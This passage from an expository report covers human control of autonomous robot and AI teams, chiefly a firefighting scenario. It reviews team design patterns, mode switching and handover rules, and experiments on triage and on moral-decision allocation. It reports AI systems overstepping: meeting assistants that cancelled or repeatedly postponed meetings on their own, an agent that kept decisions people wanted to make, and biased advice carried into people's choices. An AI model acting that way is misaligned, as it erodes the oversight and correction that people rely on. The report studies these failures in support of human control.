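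An invented example shows the trade-off. During a fire, robots make 1,000 choices, 20 of which should go to the commander. With a high threshold for asking, the robots refer 18 of the 20, along with 5% of the 980 routine choices. The commander gets 67 questions, and the robots decide two important cases without asking. With a lower threshold, they refer 19 of the 20 and 20% of the routine choices, so the commander gets 215 questions. The lower threshold catches one more important case but adds 148 questions, and the extra work may cause the commander to rush or miss something else.

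A team can depend less on the robots' judgement by setting triggers that are easier to detect. The brigade could require approval before a robot touches any person, enters a room above a certain temperature or leaves its assigned area, however confident it is. People could also step in without being asked, such as when a firefighter sees a robot heading for a weak floor before the robot notices the problem. So the argument doesn't require every machine to recognise its own limits, as long as someone or something in the team recognises the important exceptions.

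This version is more plausible, but it would still miss some cases. In van Diggelen and colleagues' example, a drone encountered a funeral procession. Its software would have detected nothing wrong, and nobody had set a trigger for mourners. An operator watching the camera feed could have noticed them, but one responsible for 20 drones might not have been looking.

### Whether the person can still respond

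Even a well-timed question is of little use if the commander has lost track of the situation and can't answer it properly. Tsamados and colleagues warn that this could start a vicious cycle, because an organisation may conclude that people are no use in emergencies and automate even more.

Supporters of team design reply that this is a reason to give people a better role. Under positive control, the commander contributes throughout the search and so has some idea of what is going on when a hard question comes up. Training can also help, and *What it takes to control AI by design* proposes that people keep learning to keep up with advances in machine learning. Both ideas are sensible, but regular involvement takes up the attention that delegation was supposed to save. A brigade would have to find out whether its commanders can contribute often enough to stay prepared without becoming overloaded.

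Team design also has to keep manual controls working even if people seldom use them. In the hose task, Johnson's team gave 99% of its arm commands by dragging a virtual arm into place. The virtual arm showed whether the robot could reach the new position. For the other 1%, the operator controlled individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five attempts would have failed without that option. A designer looking only at how often people used the joint controls might have removed them.

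Human involvement can also make results worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decisions in particular, but better on tasks that involved creating something. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't.

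These results count against the assumption that adding a person to a capable machine makes the team more successful. They don't rule out teams in which a person sets the goals and the machine makes the technical judgements. But a commander who can overrule robots with better judgement will sometimes do so wrongly, and a brigade that wants human control may have to accept some of those mistakes. Good design can reduce them, for example by showing the commander when the robots have information that the commander lacks.

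Weaknesses in noticing and responding also combine. As an invented example, suppose the robots refer 90% of the important cases and the commander handles 90% of those well. The team then handles 81% of the important cases as the commander would want. Better robots might refer 99% but work so smoothly that the commander loses track of the situation and handles only 60% of the referred cases well, which lowers the team's figure to 59%. Improving the machines alone can therefore leave a team with less control in the cases where control matters most.

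### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Some critics think the language of teams makes these arrangements sound better than they are. Shneiderman named Johnson and colleagues when he objected to the word "teammate." He argues that designers who stop thinking of computers as partners will make better use of what computers do well, such as sensing and displaying large amounts of information. He also argues that being clear that people are responsible should encourage designers to support human ingenuity in new situations.

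Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that ordinary automation is like a subordinate because it stays within its program, while an autonomous system is more like a teammate because it can learn and adapt. In their model, people and machines achieve "teaming control" by each forming a picture of the situation, contributing to a common understanding and doing their share of the work.

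That phrase can hide the difference between a team's control over a fire and a person's control over the team. The robots might coordinate their search among themselves, put out the flames and rescue everyone, while the commander has no way to change their priorities. Tsamados and colleagues' claim that control is a product of collaboration raises the same difficulty.

Wilson and colleagues are mainly concerned with the phrase "human in the loop". They define *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of such language to put an AI system in the best possible light. They warn only in passing that "collaboration" may make machines seem human, but their objection applies to "teammate" too, because a reassuring label can take the place of evidence about what the person does. On their reading of EU data protection law, people have certain rights to information and explanation only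 when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so a company could also benefit legally from claiming that a human takes part, even if that person's involvement makes no difference.

Most of the argument for team design doesn't depend on calling the machine a "teammate". A commander can set goals and limits for a tool, and a tool can handle local changes, display its state and sound an alarm. Shneiderman's own design principles include continuous displays, informative feedback and quick, reversible actions, which overlap considerably with observability and directability. He and Johnson could probably agree on much of the control panel for a search robot, even while disagreeing about whether to call the robot a teammate.

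But the word "teammate" may make one premise, that the robot will speak up when something is wrong, seem more plausible than it is. We expect a good human teammate to notice problems and report them, even if nobody told them to look. If the commander expects the same of a robot because the brigade calls it a teammate, its silence will seem reassuring. But the robot may be silent either because everything is fine or because it has mistaken an exceptional case for a routine one, and the commander can't tell which from the silence alone.

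## The main team designs and what each demands

Because the commander can learn so little from silence, the brigade has to decide before the search what the robots may do alone, when they must report and who can take over from whom. In their paper on team design patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues describe five ways for military teams to settle this. The designs differ in what people control, when they control it and who has control. With three options for each, there are 27 combinations, and the five are the ones that matter most in the debate about military AI. Lane assist, where the driver and the car steer together, is an example of one of the others.

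### Real-time control by one person

In this design, a person sees what is happening, tells the machine what to do and sees the result. The machine does exactly as told. The design includes steering by joystick and supervisory control. For example, a soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone can look at its pictures and weigh the mission against the fact that the flight may invade the privacy of people below.

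The soldier in command needs situation awareness, a reliable link and enough time to react. Even with the first two, events can move too fast. If a sagging ceiling falls after three seconds and the commander takes four to notice it and order a robot out, the order comes too late, even with a perfect camera picture. In a more complex environment, the commander must take in more before giving a sensible order. Each extra robot adds to this load, up to the limit called fan-out, the number of robots one person can control effectively.

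### Real-time control by several people

When one person cannot keep up, several can share the work, as the Reaper's crew does. The pilot and the sensor operator sit together at a ground station and talk remotely to the mission coordinator and the intelligence analyst. No one member needs to know everything about the situation as long as the crew collectively does, an arrangement researchers call distributed situation awareness. In the warehouse, one firefighter could steer, another read the thermal images and a third keep track of the floor plan.

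The crew must also get each fact to the person who needs it. Suppose the analyst recognises a school bus five seconds before the pilot fires, but needs eight seconds to explain this to the pilot. The pilot then fires without knowing about the bus. More complex missions call for more specialists. Four people form 6 pairs who may need to talk, and eight people form 28. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell had a mild version of this problem when they divided the town between them. It is also harder to say who was responsible for a decision when several people contributed to it.

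### Prior control through detailed instructions

When real-time control is impossible or too risky, a person can give the machine a precise plan hours or days ahead. Control may be impossible for the same reasons that armed forces want autonomous machines, or too risky because a radio signal would reveal the team's position to an enemy. If the plan covers every morally important situation, the machine has no moral decisions left to make.

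This requires what van Diggelen and colleagues call *anticipatory awareness*, the ability to imagine the situations the machine may meet. It goes further than the forecasting in ordinary situation awareness, which predicts how current events will develop in the near future. For example, the planner who routed a drone around a village's sacred buildings had anticipated the buildings but not the funeral.

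Prior control can work in situations that are fast but simple. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that can fire at missiles by itself, operates autonomously only in open water against fast incoming missiles. As van Diggelen and colleagues explain in their 2023 chapter, such targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm there.

Complexity and delay are more damaging. Suppose a plan depends on 20 independent facts, each with a 5% chance of changing in any hour. The chance that all 20 still hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, after one hour and 13% after two. If the plan depends on only five such facts, the chance that they all still hold after one hour is 77%. This is why users of the Harpy benefit from its two-hour limit, and why a plan for a burning building goes out of date so quickly.

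### Control by goals

When people can't specify the actions a system should take, they can give it a goal instead. For example, a driver enters a destination into a navigation system, and the system chooses the route. The driver needs to anticipate road conditions and to have *system understanding*, a good enough idea of how the system turns goals into actions. Here, it is enough to know that the system will stick to roads and obey basic traffic rules, without knowing how the software works.

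Goals and instructions lie on a continuum. "Search room 12, then room 14" is close to an instruction, "search the east wing" leaves more for the robots to decide, and "save as many people as possible" leaves almost everything for them to decide. The vaguer the goal, the more the commander has to know about how the robots will interpret it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues use the fictional film *Slaughterbots* (2017) to show how this can fail. In the film, swarms of tiny drones kill political opponents whose photographs somebody has uploaded. To control such a drone, its operator would have to know whether it attacks a target surrounded by bystanders, how it tells similar people apart and what it does when a face is half hidden. An operator is unlikely to know all this. Even if the operator trusts the manufacturer and the certifying agency to have built the drone properly, they did not make the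 moral decision either, because they were far from the attack and did not know its circumstances.

Giving robots a goal works better in changing conditions than giving them a detailed plan, because they can replan if, for example, a corridor collapses. But a complex setting creates more situations where the robots may misinterpret the goal, and if they act fast, the commander may not discover the mistake until after they have acted.

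### Calling a play

Sports coaches can give detailed instructions in a few words because their players have learned a set of plays. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* applies this idea to unmanned military vehicles. In one prototype for planning air missions, the user picks a play such as "airfield denial" and supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The play already defines the mission as an approach, an attack and a return, and the software fills in the rest. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections, but the user can also specify more detail in any part of it, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation.

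Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a person can combine: a goal to reach, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things to include, and a *policy* that ranks outcomes for situations nobody can foresee. For all but the policy, the machine must report if it cannot comply. In Miller's prototype, the software would report a problem if the targets were too far away for the aircraft's fuel. A fire commander might call "primary search" and add "east wing first" and "stay out of the paint store". The robots would then have to report if the only way into the east wing was through the paint store.

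A playbook also limits the plans the machine can produce. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes eight levels of automation and applies them to a fleet of uncrewed boats. Under "play delegation", the software picks from predefined plays, and the person has some time to veto its choice. Under "goal delegation", the software can also generate new tasks, and the person can intervene only after it has started. The commander of a team that uses plays can therefore study every type of plan beforehand.

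This design is weak when a situation fits none of the plays. The brigade can add more plays, but ten plays with three yes-or-no options each already make 80 variants, and a commander under pressure may not remember what each one does. Plays save time only if the people and the machines interpret each play's name the same way.

### Human-machine teaming

In the other designs, people exercise control either during the task or before it. In the teaming design, people and machines work without communicating unless they need to coordinate. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots searching a house. The robots enter the tight and dangerous spaces first. One detects a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, who secure the area and investigate. The other uses its thermal camera to find an insurgent in a closet and guides the soldiers to him. The soldiers have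 less to do than if they were steering the robots, but they must stay ready to step in.

The soldiers also need *justified trust* that the robots will do the right things, coordinate when necessary and pursue the right goals. Such trust grows slowly, and a clean record can mislead. A robot that goes wrong in 5% of searches has an 8% chance of completing 50 searches without a mistake. A long record in ordinary houses may also be weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a chemical warehouse. Unjustified trust does the most damage when events move too fast for the team to talk, because the soldiers then have to rely on whatever the robots do without them.

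Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that meaningful control through teaming was "not yet feasible" because AI showed only elementary forms of team behaviour. Their 2024 conference paper cited language-model research from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then, so its account of what machines can do is out of date. But trust in a more capable machine still has to be justified for the kind of work it will be doing.

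### Moving decisions during the work

A team does not have to use one design for the whole job. Under *dynamic task allocation*, decisions pass between person and machine as the work goes on. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, describe four versions, using surveillance drones and surgical robots as examples:

- The person watches all the machine's work, notices when a decision is morally sensitive and takes over. The machine needs no moral ability, but it must be able to stop and resume at any time.
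- The person watches only for morally sensitive decisions. When the person takes over, the machine explains the situation.
- The person does other work while the machine watches for such decisions. When it finds one, it hands over the work, explains what is at stake and helps the person decide.
- People state their values beforehand, and the machine both recognises the sensitive decisions and makes them. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues considered this impossible with existing technology.

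An explanation can affect the person's decision. In the surgical example, a doctor interrupts the robot to fix a complication, and the robot points out that the repair could reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that conflicts with the patient's earlier decision. But the robot chooses what to mention, so it may bias the doctor without anyone intending it.

When people watch for sensitive decisions, they become overloaded if there are too many drones, and their attention drifts if too little happens. If they miss a decision, the machine makes it by default. Having the machine watch spares them this work, but it must then recognise the decision and hand it over quickly enough. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) treats the handover as a separate phase of the work and assumes that the person keeps some attention on the machine even while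 it runs by itself.

If the commander needs 45 seconds to catch up, a robot must recognise a hard choice at least 45 seconds before someone has to make it. This is harder in a complex, changing environment, because a faster fire gives the robot less warning and a more complicated building gives it more to explain.

Coordinating robots takes effort, even with software help. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes a software assistant that helped one supervisor plan and schedule the work of search robots. It gave the supervisor less to remember but required more interactions, and the early version did not scale well to larger teams.

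The mixed design of van Tuijn and colleagues divides decisions by risk. Software on the uncrewed boats interprets sensor data and ranks possible actions, and the operator can check the data and overrule the ranking. The boats make routine manoeuvres by themselves but need approval before doing anything dangerous or likely to escalate a conflict. Planners can lock critical tasks to this approval mode before the mission, so nobody can switch them to automatic at sea.

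However, in approval mode an action also goes ahead when a visible veto period runs out, so an operator who is looking elsewhere could allow an escalation without knowing it. A fire brigade that used such a scheme to choose between casualties should treat no response as a refusal. The scheme is still a concept, and Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves warn of *mode confusion*, in which the operator misunderstands who is in control.

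### Who may switch modes

Mode confusion is more likely when the machine can change modes too. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) calls a system *human-initiative* if only the person can change the level of autonomy, *AI-initiative* if only the machine can, and *mixed-initiative* if both can.

Letting only the person switch keeps responsibility clear. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), driving automation also performs better and is more acceptable to drivers when they set its level than when it adapts fully by itself. But an overloaded person may not notice the need to switch. A machine could detect that need, but it could also hand a problem to someone who is not ready, as in the two-second handover.

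If the operator and the software can both switch control modes, they may end up overriding each other. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) identified this conflict in tests with a real robot. Its software monitors the robot's progress towards its goal and changes the mode when progress is poor. If a commander took over a search robot and held it still to listen for voices, software that measures only progress would detect that the robot had stopped advancing and might take back control.

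One remedy is to give the person priority. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes a model in which the machine gets control from the person only if both agree, but the person can take control without the machine's agreement. The model includes the cost of switching and the probability that the person steps in when the machine has not asked.

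An invented example shows why that probability matters. Suppose the team loses 10 points if a robot stays in control instead of the commander. It loses 4 points for the attention the commander needs to take over, and another 3 if the robot sends a request. If the commander steps in unprompted 80% of the time, the average loss without a request is 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. With a request, the loss is 4 + 3 = 7 points, so the robot should not ask. If the commander steps in only 30% of the time, the average loss without a request rises to 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11 points, so the robot should ask. The robot's requests are therefore more valuable when the commander is less attentive.

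Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated this probability to real operators. Their model also assumes that a takeover always works if both sides agree, which is optimistic when the commander has lost track of the search. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) advises that people should be able to do the task without fully using the automation if necessary, which would make a takeover more likely to succeed. Giving the person priority can also go wrong when the person can't act. If the commander faints while steering, the robot should at least be allowed to stop or back away from the flames.

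### When a robot should wait for an answer

A robot that has asked for a decision also needs to know what to do until the answer comes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran into this problem with software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered in time. Another followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

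Their solution was to compare the value of the person's decision and the machine's, the chance of a reply and the cost of delay. In a simple version, replies arrive at a constant rate of *r* per minute, so the average wait is 1/*r* minutes. The person's choice is worth *H*, the machine's choice is worth *M*, and each minute of waiting costs *c*. Waiting is then worth H − c/r on average, while acting at once is worth M. So waiting pays when:

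r(H − M) > c

The left side is the rate at which waiting improves the decision, and the right side is the rate at which it does harm.

Suppose a robot asks its commander whether to force a door, which might feed air to the fire. The numbers here are invented. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.25 per minute, so the average wait is four minutes. The commander's choice is worth 10 and the robot's is worth 6. If each minute of waiting reduces the value of the commander's choice by 0.5, waiting is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8, and the robot should wait. If the fire is spreading faster and each minute reduces the value by 2, waiting is worth only 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, and the robot should act at once. The two options are equally good when each minute reduces the value by 1.

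The robot may have a third option, a *holding action* that gives more time for an answer without settling the question, such as spraying water on the door to slow the fire. If spraying reduces the outcome's value by 1 but brings the loss from waiting back down from 2 to 0.5 per minute, waiting is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, which is better than acting at once. The office assistants could similarly postpone a meeting, and Scerri and colleagues' improved version chose one long delay over many short ones. A holding action is least useful when the answer is about to arrive or will probably never come.

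The assumptions of a constant reply rate and a linear cost matter a great deal. Under them, a robot that has already waited ten minutes can still expect to wait another four, so if waiting was right at the start, it is still right. Scerri and colleagues showed that in such cases the machine should leave the decision with the person indefinitely, however high the total cost might become. A time limit makes sense only if one of the assumptions fails:

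- The cost may accelerate. If it starts at 0.5 per minute and rises by 0.1 every minute, it reaches the tipping point of 1 after five minutes, and the robot should then act.
- Silence may be a sign that no answer will come. If there was a 10% chance from the start that the radio was dead, that chance rises to 50% after almost nine minutes without a reply. The expected reply rate has then halved, and waiting no longer pays even at a cost of 0.5 per minute.

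A single time limit for every question is therefore a poor design. Scerri and colleagues' users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. The reply rate also falls when several robots question the same commander, and the commander's answer may be worth less than 10 if they have lost track of the fire.

The formula also scores the person's and the machine's choices on the same scale. That is reasonable for a decision about a door, but not for a choice between casualties, which the brigade has reserved for people. Scerri and colleagues let users specify situations in which their assistants could not act alone. Under such a rule, the robot can only wait or take a holding action, and the brigade accepts the consequences of the delay.

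### Matching the design to the setting

The table compares the designs. Its entries are judgements based on how each design works, not measurements.

| Design | Workload | Response time | Predictability needed | Clarity of responsibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time, one person** | High throughout | Limited by the person and the link | Low | High | The person is overloaded or too late |
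| **Real-time, several people** | High, but divided | Slower when people must confer | Low | Medium | A fact does not reach the person who needs it |
| **Detailed instructions** | High before, none during | Immediate | High | High if the planner could foresee the case | The plan no longer fits |
| **Goals** | Medium before, low during | Immediate | Medium for the setting, high for the machine | Medium | The machine reaches the goal in an unacceptable way |
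| **Plays** | Low once everyone knows them | Short | Medium | Fairly high | No play fits |
| **Dynamic task allocation** | Low, with sudden peaks | Immediate for routine work, slow for handovers | Medium, since someone must recognise hard cases | Low around handovers | A late or missed handover |
| **Teaming** | Low to medium, never zero | Immediate unless the team must confer | Low for the setting, high for the machine's conduct | Low | Unjustified trust |

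Real-time control suits teams with a reliable link, a slow pace and few machines, especially if the situation is unfamiliar and mistakes are serious. If several specialists each hold part of the relevant knowledge, they should share control, provided they have time to talk. Detailed instructions suit short jobs in predictable places, including jobs that happen very fast. Goals are better when the route to the result keeps changing but almost any route is acceptable. Plays suit organisations that face the same kinds of emergency repeatedly and can train for them.

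Dynamic task allocation is attractive when most of the work is routine but a few decisions are not, as long as someone can spot those decisions early enough to hand them over. Teaming makes sense when people have worked with the same machines for a long time, in conditions like those they now face.

Most real jobs have several of these features at once. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect the best solution will usually be to settle as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for late adjustments. Soldiers who tried a robot team in the researchers' virtual-reality laboratory also wanted human control, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions.

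The brigade could set fixed limits before the warehouse fire, and the commander could call a search play on arrival. While the robots wait for an answer about casualties, they could slow the fire or keep a route open.

No combination works everywhere. If the radio is dead and the building is unfamiliar, people cannot make the choices that the brigade has reserved for them, either beforehand or as they arise. If the robots are likely to face such choices, the brigade can restrict the robots to rooms where these choices are unlikely, or keep the robots outside.

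## Experiments that compared team designs

Researchers have tested several team designs on volunteers and professionals, mostly in computer simulations of hospitals, fires and search robots. The experiments are small, but in them researchers recorded behavior that is hard to predict from a description of the design, such as how often people take back a decision that a machine should not have made.

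### Sixteen patients and nine beds

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested three team designs on medical triage, which means deciding which patients get which care. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon run out of beds for Covid patients. The 21 participants had no medical background. Each played a doctor who could send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Each round had 16 patients, three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and patients could get worse while they waited.

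Every participant did four rounds:

- They worked alone.
- An agent gave them statistics and advice, and they made every decision.
- They divided the patients with an agent, which triaged its share by itself.
- The agent triaged everyone by itself, using values that the participant had stated beforehand.

When the agent made decisions, it used a score. A patient's symptoms were worth 1 to 3 points. The patient's fitness and the participant's views on age, sex, profession and marital status could add or subtract up to one point. The agent assigned patients with a score of 3 or more to intensive care and those with a score of at least 2 but less than 3 to a ward bed, and it sent the rest home.

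Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who would favour older people, women, married people and care workers. The agent has to place a single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His score starts at 2 and drops by 0.8 to 1.2, so the agent sends him home instead of giving him a ward bed. The participant answered a few general questions, but nobody asked whether the combined effect of those answers should be to deny this man a bed.

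### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured three kinds of control. *Subjective control* is how much people feel in control. After each round, participants filled in a questionnaire about it and said how content they were with four randomly chosen decisions. Neither measure differed significantly between the rounds, but there were too few participants to conclude that the designs felt the same. Differences as large as those in the questionnaire answers would arise by chance only about one time in ten.

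*Normative control* is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience judged beforehand which decisions would comply with the triage guidelines for each patient. Each round had 16 decisions, and 54% of all decisions complied. Compliance was highest when people divided the patients with the agent, and second highest when they received advice. It was lowest when people worked alone, but not significantly lower than when the agent decided everything.

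The 54% partly reflects the shortage of beds. The nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were free, so once intensive care was full, there might be no compliant choice left for the next critical patient. A participant might also send a very ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone in worse condition. That could be good planning, but the measure would count it as a violation.

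*Moral control* is the ability to make the team follow the person's own values. If a participant favoured married patients, for example, an intensive care bed for a married patient scored +1, a ward bed 0 and home treatment −1. The average scores in the four rounds were between −0.22 and 0.12, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. They suspect that simply asking people about their values was too shallow.

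This measure is also doubtful because it detected no influence of values even in the round where the agent used the participant's stated values to make every decision. Each stated view could shift a patient's score by only 0.2 points, so it would rarely have changed where the patient went. A measure that misses values built into a program is unlikely to detect weaker influences on a person's decisions.

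The paper's abstract says that people who received advice or divided the patients "were able to exercise more control". The results support this for normative control but not for felt control. The paper also concludes that its measures of subjective control are sensitive to team design, but the differences it cites are mainly in how engaging, believable and morally burdensome people found each round, which are not the same as control.

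Participants always worked without an agent in the first round, so practice may explain some of the improvement in the rounds with one. Comparisons between the three designs with an agent are more reliable because the researchers randomised their order. Compliance was better and more simulated patients survived when the agent gave advice or divided the patients with the participant than when it was fully autonomous.

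One likely reason the agent did better with a partner who had no medical training than it did alone is that it handed over the cases its scoring rule handled worst. It passed patients to the person when several had scores within half a point of each other. It also alerted the person when a lack of beds forced it to give a patient less care than the score called for. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately. Since the agent made some of the compliant decisions itself, the high figure for how well the team followed the rules is only indirect evidence of the person's control.

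### What health professionals noticed

An earlier study, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), used a similar simulation with seven health professionals, who thought aloud during the task and were interviewed afterwards. They worked alone first, then with advice, then with the patients divided between person and agent, and finally with the autonomous agent. One participant missed the round with divided patients because of technical problems. Because the order was fixed, practice or fatigue could have affected the participants' opinions.

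The professionals felt in control when the agent only gave advice. They found dividing the patients with the agent harder than one might expect from the compliance figures in the later study. Most had trouble keeping an overview, because every bed the agent filled was no longer available for their own patients. Some tried to watch everything the agent did, which used up the time that dividing the patients was supposed to save. Others relied on the agent and concentrated on their own patients. Everyone valued being able to change which patients the agent took.

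None of the seven participants felt in control of the autonomous agent, even though it used values they had given it. They could watch it but not overrule it, and it worked too fast for them to follow. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Six liked this design least, and the seventh would accept it only with a way to overrule the agent. The paper gives different numbers for how many liked advice best: three, five and all seven.

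People can have prior control without feeling it, so these interviews do not prove that the professionals had none. But the professionals also felt least responsible for patients with the autonomous agent, and someone who doesn't feel responsible has little reason to check what the agent is doing or to correct its instructions before the next shift. A fire brigade that relies on prior control should therefore make sure its commanders know which of the robots' rules they set.

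### Whose judgement is the advice?

The professionals' feeling of control under the advice design may have been partly mistaken. Many changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them. They thought its advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best", but van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the answers of ten non-experts.

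Biased advice is a harder test of whether the person really decides. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) had people do simulated pandemic triage with an agent. A thesis version of the study, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), reports that some participants worked with a biased agent and others with an unbiased one, and that neither agent explained its advice. Participants had the final say on every patient, but the agent's bias still carried over into the team's decisions.

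Medical training only partly protects people from following bad advice. According to *Do as AI say*, physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to reject inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a colleague. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it. In a study by Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients and then saw an AI system's estimates. LISAvienna, which promotes the life sciences in Vienna, reports that the AI shifted the physicians' estimates by about 30% on average. This shows how much an AI can influence people even when it only gives advice, though the shifts were not necessarily errors, since the AI may have been right.

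*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople deciding what care to seek frequently ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT. People may trust their own judgement more when deciding whether to see a doctor than when deciding how to share out intensive care beds.

The form of the advice also matters. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but when a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a description of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. This is a reason for the warehouse commander to prefer a robot that reports "the stairs beside this casualty are unstable" to one that recommends "rescue the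 other casualty first". The commander would still depend on the robot to describe the stairs correctly.

### An agent that decides who decides

Dynamic task allocation works only if the team can identify morally sensitive decisions. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), an agent did this. The 72 participants, recruited from a university and personal contacts, supervised the search of 14 offices in a simulated burning building. The agent rated the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the participant, who could always take a decision back from the agent or hand one to it.

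The ratings came from formulas that Verhagen and colleagues fitted to the judgements of 54 people, after asking expert firefighters which facts mattered. One formula covers whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim. If the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the sensitivity is:

M = 6.47 − 0.05R

*R* is the number of minutes the building can keep burning before it collapses. The rating is 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

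Each participant worked with two agents. The less autonomous agent handed the participant every decision rated above 3.5, and the more autonomous one handed over only those rated above 5.0. Both would therefore hand over the decision with 20 minutes left, but with 40 minutes left the more autonomous agent would make it alone. The less autonomous agent handed over 71% of decisions, and the more autonomous one handed over 19%.

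The people who supplied the ratings also said how comfortable they would be with an agent making the decision. On average, they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a rating of 4.2. By that standard, the more autonomous agent kept some decisions that it should have passed to the participant, and a participant in full control would have taken them back. Participants did so only 27% of the time.

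The table shows how the two agents compared. An effect size expresses how large a difference is relative to how much the results vary.

| Measure | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control score (0–100)** | 50.6 | 46.9 | 0.26 |
| **Trust in its morality (0–7)** | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| **Trust in its competence (0–7)** | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.11, not significant |
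| **Overriding its choice of who decides** | Less often | More often | 0.63 |

Both agents rescued nearly all the victims, with no significant difference between them.

Each participant also received one of three kinds of explanation. Some saw only the sensitivity rating, some also saw how much each fact had contributed to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw consequences overrode the agents more often than the others, with an effect size of 0.34. With the more autonomous agent, they also took back more decisions once the rating passed 4.1, while the other groups' rate stayed about the same across ratings. Seeing consequences therefore prompted people to step in on more sensitive decisions, but it did not significantly change their trust or control scores.

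Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have more autonomous agents. The overriding supports this, but participants' stated preferences are weaker evidence. Only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the agents, even though one passed on almost four times as many decisions as the other. A commander who doesn't notice that the robots have started keeping most of the decisions is unlikely to object. Of the 38 who did notice a difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 had no preference.

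### A score set by the weakest link

The control score in this experiment combines five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how well people felt able to do the job, including whether they had an overview and enough time
- how much they knew about the situation, tested by questions during two pauses
- how much they knew about the agent, tested in the same way
- how often they were right to step in or to leave a decision where it was
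- how far they understood their own moral responsibility

The final score is the lowest of the five. Verhagen and colleagues took this method from research on automated driving, and it works as a test of traceability, which means whether the machine's behavior can be traced back to a suitable person. Someone who fails any one of the five requirements is not suitable, so high scores on the other four should not make up for a low one.

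Suppose two commanders supervise the same robots. The first is experienced but overloaded, and scores 0.3 for ability to do the job because there is no time to keep an overview. The second has plenty of time but is new to the robots, and scores 0.3 for knowledge of the agent. Each scores 0.8 or 0.9 on everything else. Each would average a respectable 0.74, but has a control score of only 0.3. That score shows that neither has good control, but not how to fix it. The overloaded commander needs fewer decisions to make, and the inexperienced one needs training.

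The lowest measure was most often knowledge of the agent, in 39% of cases. The two agents also caused different problems. Ability to do the job was lowest in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 12% with the more autonomous one, probably because people had more work when they made more of the decisions. Stepping in correctly was lowest in 19% of cases with the more autonomous agent and only 1% with the less autonomous one.

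That last difference partly follows from the scoring. The less autonomous agent handed the participant every decision that Verhagen and colleagues thought it should, so a participant who never stepped in would get full marks for correct behaviour. With the more autonomous agent, the same participant would lose marks for missed interventions. This is a reasonable way to score control if passive supervision is a realistic danger, and the 27% figure suggests that it is. But it gave the less autonomous agent an advantage from the start, and that agent's overall lead was under four points out of 100.

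### Who switches the robot's mode

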